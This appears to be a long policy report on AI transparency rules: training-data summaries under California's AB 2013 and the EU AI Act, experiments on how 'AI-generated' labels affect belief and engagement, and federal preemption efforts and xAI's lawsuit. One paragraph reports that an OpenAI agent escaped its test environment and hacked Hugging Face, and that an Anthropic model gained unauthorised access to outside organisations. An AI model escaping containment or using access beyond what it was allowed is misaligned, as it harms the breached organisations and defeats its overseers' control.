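OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted their AB 2013 documents by the 1 January 2026 deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The law has no penalty of its own, but a short, vague document takes almost no effort to write.

Companies were much slower to publish the longer EU form, which the AI Office could not enforce for the first year. The campaign group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had released major models in Europe with only a few lines on training data in their model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026.

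The number of public summaries rose as the enforcement date of 2 August approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model's release. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries by 7 August, and the lab had found 80 by early December. The timing strongly suggests that the threat of fines led companies to publish.

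Quality improved less. The lab had graded 64 summaries by December, on transparency and on usefulness to readers such as copyright owners. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the largest developers. In August the lab had found that no company named the websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them. The best grades went to small or publicly funded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Pleias trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, so publishing a full list of its sources carries little risk.

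The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen were Google's, though Google sometimes covers a whole family of models in one document. Four were IBM's, despite the company's record score in the Transparency Index. The lab may have missed some summaries, since it says companies often put them on pages that are very hard to find.

The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty developers received them, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some of the requests concerned copyright and transparency,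 and focused on companies that had not published summaries or joined voluntary talks.

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The requests show that a regulator, unlike an ordinary reader, can demand information that published documents leave out.

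California has also begun to address the shortage of qualified checkers. In 2026 Newsom signed laws his office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor who can see a company's records could check the statements about training data that outsiders cannot.

Fines in Europe may take years. In October 2026 the EU published a draft procedure under which the AI Office would have five years to fine a developer. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the EU adopts the draft, a developer could still face a fine in the mid-2030s for a summary it published in 2026.

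## Experiments on what AI labels do to audiences, 2023–2026

An "AI-generated" label is a process label. It describes how content was made, so it can apply to an accurate report as well as a hoax. A platform can instead use a warning label, such as "Misleading", which describes the content's likely effect on viewers. Most of the new laws require process labels, though one of their main aims is to protect people from deception. Much of the research since 2023 has tested whether process labels can do that.

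### Headlines and articles, 2023–2024

The early experiments mostly concerned text. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and labelled some of them as AI-generated. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without a journalist checking them.

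Toff and Simon also found a negative effect, with readers trusting labelled news less even though they rated the articles as no less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources removed most of this loss of trust. But Li and Yang, who also labelled both accurate and inaccurate text, found no significant effect on accuracy ratings, credibility or sharing, according to the literature review in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025).

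Later experiments addressed two gaps in these by testing labels on pictures and video, which the labelling laws mainly target, and by measuring what labels do to the unlabelled posts around them.

### Persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels affect how much a message changes readers' minds, which matters more to a propagandist than whether readers call it accurate. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100. Few people had firm views on these policies, which included paying college athletes and importing medicines. Everyone then read a message in favour, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the policy again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about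 the author.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Messages with an AI label moved views 0.11 points more than messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than messages with a human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was significant. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so people had noticed it.

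The lower end of the interval would still allow a label to remove almost a fifth of the message's effect. Older people reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. A real label might also have a larger effect, because "Expert AI model" is more flattering than any description the law requires, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, a style that may persuade whoever the author is. But 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, so for many readers a label would confirm what they already suspected.

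Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024 each read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It did not change support for the policy or general worry about misinformation.

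In both studies, a label barely affected what people thought of the policy, so an influence campaign would lose little by complying with the law. Their results on accuracy ratings differ. Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier results conflict partly because most researchers recruited online volunteers. Recruitment can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos's team and Altay and Gilardi both used volunteers and got different results. The wording of the labels may matter more, since one label called the AI an expert and the others did not.

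Unfamiliarity with AI may also explain some of the accuracy penalty. Just over half of the people Wang's team asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The team's figures imply a penalty of roughly 0.08 points for people who first read a short, neutral explanation of it, against 0.24 for everyone else. If unfamiliarity is part of the cause, the penalty should shrink as people get used to AI, much as opposition to GM food may have eased in Vermont once labels appeared. Both studies date from mid-2024, so their estimates may already be too high.

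### True claims and false ones

Höltervennhoff's team ran the most informative test of how labels affect belief. They recruited 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU, and had each judge 24 social media posts. Each post had a claim and a picture, and there were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI picture. In another group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made pictures had one.

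The results best fit the explanation that people took a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They fit less well with labels making people more careful about every post, or about labelled posts only.

| Picture | Claim | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Fell, as intended |
| AI-generated | True | Fell |
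| Human-made | False | Rose |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

The intended effect was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. Across all the posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw none. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is about 58 right answers in 100 instead of 59. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that labels did not help.

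The reason is partly the experiment's design, in which true and false claims had AI pictures equally often. An AI label is evidence that a claim is false only if false claims come with AI pictures more often than true ones do. The label therefore carried no information about truth, and people who relied on it were bound to make mistakes. Relying on it would work better in a feed where most AI pictures accompanied hoaxes, but less well as ordinary publishers began to illustrate accurate stories with AI.

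People also kept relying on labels in the group where a third of the posts were mislabelled. Platforms do make such mistakes, as Meta did with retouched photographs.

### What people make of unlabelled posts

The worry that labels make unlabelled content look genuine comes from research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines lowered belief in those headlines but raised belief in headlines without warnings. This "implied truth effect" was about a third as large as the fall in belief.

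Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI pictures, and asked whether the events shown had happened. One group saw no labels, and the other two saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019.

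That rise seems to have come mostly from real photographs. Belief in them rose by 0.024, while belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, too little to distinguish from zero. Trusting real photographs more is a benefit, though the sample was too small to be sure that the two increases differ.

This can be reconciled with Höltervennhoff's finding that labels increased belief in some false claims, because those claims accompanied human-made pictures, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Pawelczyk's team asked whether the event in the picture took place, while Höltervennhoff's asked whether the caption was true. Both results are consistent with people trusting unlabelled real pictures a little more. That would help photojournalists, but also hoaxers who put new captions on old photographs, which AI labels cannot prevent.

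The German figures also allow a rough estimate of how complete labelling has to be. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited four platforms and found that 33% of deepfakes had a label from the platform. If a feed contained 100 fakes and the platform labelled 33, total belief in those 33 would fall by about 3 points (33 × 0.09), and belief in the other 67 would rise by about 0.7 (67 × 0.011). Labelling would therefore still reduce belief in fakes overall, as it would on these numbers whenever the platform labelled more than about one in nine. The estimate leaves out false captions on real photographs, and the size of the spillover may depend on how many labels people see.

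### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

Two experiments gave different results on whether warnings lower belief more than neutral statements of origin. In December 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed Americans misleading AI pictures with various labels. "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the German experiment, the reductions were nearly equal, at 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading".

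Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the country, the date or their inclusion of real photographs. The wording of their labels is another likely reason. The German post headed "AI-generated" carried a line stating that it contained media made with artificial intelligence, and the version headed "Misleading" carried the same line with "and may be misleading" added. Both groups were therefore told that AI had made the picture, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding a mild warning.

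*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media posts, summarizes research finding that AI labels and warnings both reduce belief in misleading posts. An AI label alone does little to change people's intention to engage with a post, while a warning, with or without an AI label, is better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. A government that mainly wants to slow the spread of hoaxes would be using the weaker tool if it required only AI labels. But AI labels are much easier to apply at scale, because a platform can read a file's origin from its metadata, whereas someone has to judge whether a post misleads.

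A label's wording affects what people understand. Epstein and colleagues (2023) found that people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to deceive them. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous labels led people to avoid the content. They ran two online experiments with 760 people on imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. China's notices for "possibly" and "suspected" AI-generated content are deliberately ambiguous, because the platform often doesn't know whether AI generated the content.

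A more detailed label can still mislead readers about how much of the work AI did. In *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026), 32 people read news articles presented as joint work by a journalist and an AI. Each article came with one of four disclosures: a line of text, a timeline of who did what, a timeline arranged by task, or a chatbot that answered questions. The line of text, which is closest to what the laws require, was the worst at showing how the work was divided. But the timeline of who did what made AI's part seem larger in articles that people had mostly written, and the timeline by task made the human part seem larger in articles that AI had mostly written. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how large they are.

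### Whether people notice the label

In a German experiment reported in Hedrih (2026), *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, people read a short text about nutrition, with or without a note that AI had written it. The note made no meaningful difference to their ratings, but only about 42% of those shown it remembered any mention of a source. Gallegos's team also found no effect, but they told readers who the author was, and nearly all the readers believed it. The German result may only show that a small note is easy to miss.

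Labels attract attention when they sit beside a picture in a laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Each face was either unlabelled or labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the labels were sometimes wrong. People's eyes stopped more often but more briefly on labelled faces, and did not spend longer on them overall. Brain responses varied with the label but were much the same for real and AI faces. Wrong labels prompted a stronger signal of the kind associated with reconsidering what one has seen.

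The team concluded that viewers have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label. That goes a bit far, because the team had deliberately chosen AI faces that people in an earlier online test could reliably recognise as AI. The viewers might have been able to tell the faces apart if asked, even though their brain signals were similar.

On real platforms the labels are much less prominent. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen cites Michael Wessel, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, who says Meta's own figures show only about 0.006% of users engaging with its AI labels. Engaging presumably means tapping on a label, so many more people may have seen one. Wessel believes that platforms deliberately make the labels hard to spot, because a discreet label meets the rules without putting anyone off. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would move its notice from the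 video description to directly below the player, and onto the picture itself in short videos.

Prominent labels might lose their effect over time. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues that people will learn to ignore AI labels as they ignore cookie banners. This is plausible, but most of the experiments show people labels in a single sitting, so they can't confirm it. More usefully, Irfan proposes that regulators require platforms to measure how many users can explain what a label means and how many wrongly conclude that unlabelled posts are authentic, and to repeat the tests whenever they redesign their feeds.

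### Likes, shares and clicks

In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, cited in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. But people also seem to like posts less when they carry an AI label.

The largest body of field evidence comes from TikTok, which began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content in 2023. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses before and after the policy. The final version, published in 2026, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

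TikTok's data alone cannot fully separate the label's effect from the content's, because nobody assigned labels to posts at random. The researchers therefore added eight experiments, in which disclosure again reduced engagement. Carney's team found that viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Lower quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the reaction. The drop in engagement disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded demanding to use, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. For news, Wang's team favours a different explanation, that people trust a machine's work less than a person's. Both could be right, since few readers of an article about basic income feel a personal connection to its author.

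Laboratory estimates are far larger. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table gives the fall in emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with the human-created label.

| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as an influencer's sunset | 24 | 46 |
| Factual, such as a product explanation | 13 | 27 |

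Showing the label only after people had seen an emotional post reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced content by about 13 points but made no difference for wholly AI-generated content. Seeger's team compared AI labels with a "human-created" label, which ordinary posts don't have and which may itself make a post more appealing. Participants also knew what they were looking at, whereas many TikTok users scroll past the notice. The gap between the two results resembles the gap between laboratory and supermarket tests of food labels.

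Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs with 911 people. The labels helped people recognise AI content, and how far people trusted a label depended on its design, but their willingness to like, comment or share did not change significantly. A loss as small as TikTok's would be hard to detect with 911 people. In preliminary results from another large video platform, plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after it introduced a disclosure policy, but labelled AI videos attracted more engagement than unlabelled ones. These two findings look contradictory, but they are based on different comparisons. An honest label may reassure viewers about a video they already suspect is artificial, even if the same label puts them off one they would otherwise have taken for a person's own work.

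Advertisers report the heaviest losses. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, said in August 2026 that AI labels cut click rates on advertisements by a third, according to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026). The bureau accepts this loss where AI could mislead consumers, but says labelling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". It has an interest in narrow labelling rules, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

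### How creators have responded

A creator who expects an AI label to reduce likes has a reason not to disclose. In August 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined automated accounts posting AI content on TikTok. According to Rijsbosch's team, the account holders had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. By the summer of 2026, platforms were applying a larger share of the labels themselves.

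China has the longest experience with a general labelling duty that covers users. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), written nearly ten months after the 2025 measures took effect, describes a market for ways to avoid the label. Some AI companies comply, but others sell watermark-free output as a premium feature or leave the watermark off by default in their services for customers abroad. Users who don't want to declare their AI content can choose from many watermark-removal tools. Unlabelled AI videos still circulate on major platforms after repeated enforcement campaigns, and the platforms' detection software has wrongly flagged human creators' work as AI. Those creators risk the same loss of engagement as creators who did use AI.

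## Attempts to override or strike down AI disclosure laws, 2025–2026

Opponents of state AI laws can try to persuade Congress to override them, as the food industry did with Vermont's GM labelling law in 2016, or persuade a court that a law violates the US Constitution. By early December 2026, neither method had removed California's main disclosure laws, AB 2013 on training data and SB 942 on marking AI content.

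The federal proposals differed in what they would have done to these two laws.

| Federal proposal | Marks on AI content | Training-data summaries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Overridden for ten years | Overridden for ten years | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Clause for the defence bill, November 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | Left out of the bill |
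| Executive order, December 2025 | Not overridden | Not overridden | Justice Department backed lawsuits against other state laws |
| House draft, June 2026 | Generators' duty overridden for three years | Overridden for three years | A revised bill followed in July |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | No published text | No published text | Senators still negotiating in September |
| Three bills pending in December 2026 | Apparently spared | Apparently spared | None is law |

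### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI-specific law for ten years. The clause expressly covered documentation and data-handling requirements, so California could not have enforced AB 2013 or SB 942. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, argued that state regulation would slow market growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Senators' opposition to the idea was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed, and he has since worked on another override.

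States kept legislating, increasingly through disclosure mandates. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills on the most advanced models, all centred on transparency. The bills left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, including developers' liability for harm. An override of state AI laws would therefore mostly affect disclosure rules.

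In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to use the annual defence bill to bar states from enforcing their AI laws. President Trump supported him, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the plan "a poison pill". Negotiators left the ban out of the final text, released in early December.

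Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so companies had to keep complying with state laws unless a court ruled otherwise, as Patel explains in *State AI Laws Are Live. The Feds Want Them Gone*. The order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. States on the list risked losing some federal broadband money.

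In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026. Its grounds for challenging state laws include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal law, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. But the Justice Department's best-known interventions did not concern disclosure. In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, the only state law the order singled out. The department objected that the law exempts systems used to increase diversity, as Barnes & Thornburg's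 *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. It made no argument about interstate commerce in its complaint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused to suspend the ban on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and in October gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that the company had blocked the ban.

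### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

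*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a document from Trahan's office, lists the laws affected. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, would have become national standards that state attorneys general could help to enforce. AB 2013 would have lapsed. The part of SB 942 that makes companies mark AI-generated images, audio and video would also have lapsed, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have written voluntary standards instead.

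Trahan's office justified overriding AB 2013 by pointing out that it has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest companies. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not to exempt OpenAI or Google. The federal duties the office describes concern catastrophic risk, so the largest developers would apparently have had no duty in the United States to describe their training data. They would still have had to publish summaries of that data in Europe, where they must also mark AI content, and anyone can read those summaries online.

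The draft left states free to regulate how people and companies use AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where the line between development and deployment falls. Training-data summaries are hard to classify, because they describe how a company built a model but are due when it releases the model to the public. Trahan's office counted them as development. California's law on bots that pose as people would presumably have survived, because it concerns use. The requirement that social networks show hidden marks starting in 2027 probably would have survived too, but the networks would have had fewer marks to show.

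The draft had opponents in industry, civil society and organised labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who supports federal safety rules, calls the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

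### The Senate draft and the later bills

A revised House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to make sure that no state law lapsed before its federal replacement was ready, which suggests that the bill kept some override of state laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

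In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe releases. Stan (2026) summarises these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report that relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Without a text, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would override state rules on content marks or training-data summaries.

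By December the leading bills had moved away from a broad override. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares Trahan's latest version of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. California's two disclosure laws would probably survive any of them. The Senate negotiators' bill could still take a different approach.

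### What AI companies asked for and spent

AI companies have disagreed more about whether to override state laws before a national rule exists than about whether to have a national rule. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times essay. He wanted Congress to require large developers to publish their testing policies, and accepted that this standard could then replace state laws.

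OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to federal filings. The filings give only a total for all subjects, so they don't show how much OpenAI spent on disclosure rules.

Far more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, which campaigns for a single national AI policy, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports transparency rules and opposes overriding state laws unless stronger federal ones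 replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws.

These sums don't measure opposition to disclosure alone, because Leading the Future's donors also care about liability, chips and taxes, and Anthropic's donation went to the other side.

### One national rule or many state ones

The main argument for an override is the cost of complying with many different laws. A Justice Department memo on the task force says that state-by-state regulation makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The strength of this argument depends on the kind of disclosure. A company can post one summary of its training data on its website and use it in every state, as long as the states ask similar questions. Requirements to mark files are harder to reconcile. If one state required a visible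 label that another prohibited, or two states required incompatible hidden marks, an image generator would have to treat users differently depending on where they lived.

The case for state laws is that states have passed AI disclosure rules and Congress has passed no general one. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum into "a federal ceiling", so that legislatures could not respond to new harms. The three-year limit partly meets this objection, since the override would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said any national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On disclosure, the June draft nearly met that test for safety plans, which it made a national requirement, but failed it for training data and content marks, where it offered no compulsory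 replacement.

### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its 55-page complaint it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said gave away no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing.

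The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has recognised that a trade secret can be property. xAI says competitors who learned where its data came from could collect the same data for their own models. The law also covers models released as early as 2022, before California adopted it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could help xAI, because a company has a stronger claim if it had reason to expect secrecy when it developed the information.

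xAI's difficulty is showing that the law requires it to publish a secret at all. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had written about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Sokhansanj adds that if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, a company can comply without revealing anything valuable.

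The vagueness that makes the summaries of little use to authors therefore helps protect the law in court. A law that required a list of every dataset would give companies a much stronger trade-secret claim, unless it let them withhold some details, as SB 53 does. xAI also argued that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because it does not define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

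Compelled speech is the more serious challenge, and the outcome depends largely on which test the court applies.

| Test | What California must show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, with no more compulsion than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early record |
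| The Zauderer test | A factual, uncontroversial statement about a product, without an undue burden | California and its supporters |

Bernal relied on *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision under which a law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's claim that consumers could learn nothing useful from them, but left open whether California had demanded more than it needed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". To suspend the law, however, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

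The intermediate test is a problem for California because the law must actually advance the state's interest in informing consumers, and the first summaries told them very little. If California replies that it can demand more detail, it strengthens xAI's trade-secret argument. The Zauderer test would largely avoid this problem. A statement about a company's own data also fits that test better than the cancer warning on glyphosate, which required sellers to take a position in a scientific dispute.

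### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its May brief, as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, took California's side in July. In *xAI v. Bonta*, its page on the case, it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate facts about commercial products. AI researchers also filed a brief, arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

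The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Second Circuit had the same worry about Vermont's milk label in 1996. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules, and companies must still publish their summaries.

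The decision could affect more than training-data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the judges apply strict scrutiny broadly, companies could use the ruling against SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Even intermediate scrutiny would give them firmer grounds to sue and perhaps delay new rules. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief for California, expects the state to win. The judges could also avoid the larger question by holding only that xAI had not shown enough to suspend the law.

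The same court's handling of California's climate laws is a useful guide. In November 2025 it blocked enforcement of SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, while the appeal continued. A companion law on greenhouse gas emissions, SB 253, stayed in effect. According to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*, the judges at the hearing asked mainly about SB 261's extensive and potentially controversial disclosures, companies' need to get emissions data from others, and what counts as commercial speech. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose facts about their own products, so it is more like SB 253. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to challenge, because its safety frameworks require companies to state judgements about future catastrophes.

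### Compulsory labels on parody and social media

In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839, a California law that required labels on AI content. The law, passed in 2024, restricted deceptive election videos but allowed parody if it carried a label in text as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. Mendez had blocked most of the law in October 2024, finding that the label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video and obscured the joke.

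The ruling on AB 2839 does not threaten most laws on marking AI content. AB 2839 regulated political speech by individuals, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and its required label interfered with their message. SB 942 instead requires the company that runs the generator to add a hidden mark, which does not change how the picture looks. In September 2026 California removed SB 942's visible disclosure rule, the part most open to a compelled-speech challenge, though it did so for other reasons.

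Warnings that carry the state's opinion are more vulnerable to legal challenge than factual labels. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked a federal court to stop California from requiring mental health warnings on social networks. It argues that the state may not force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A label saying that AI generated a picture is easier to defend than one calling the picture misleading, because a company can check its own records to see whether AI generated it.
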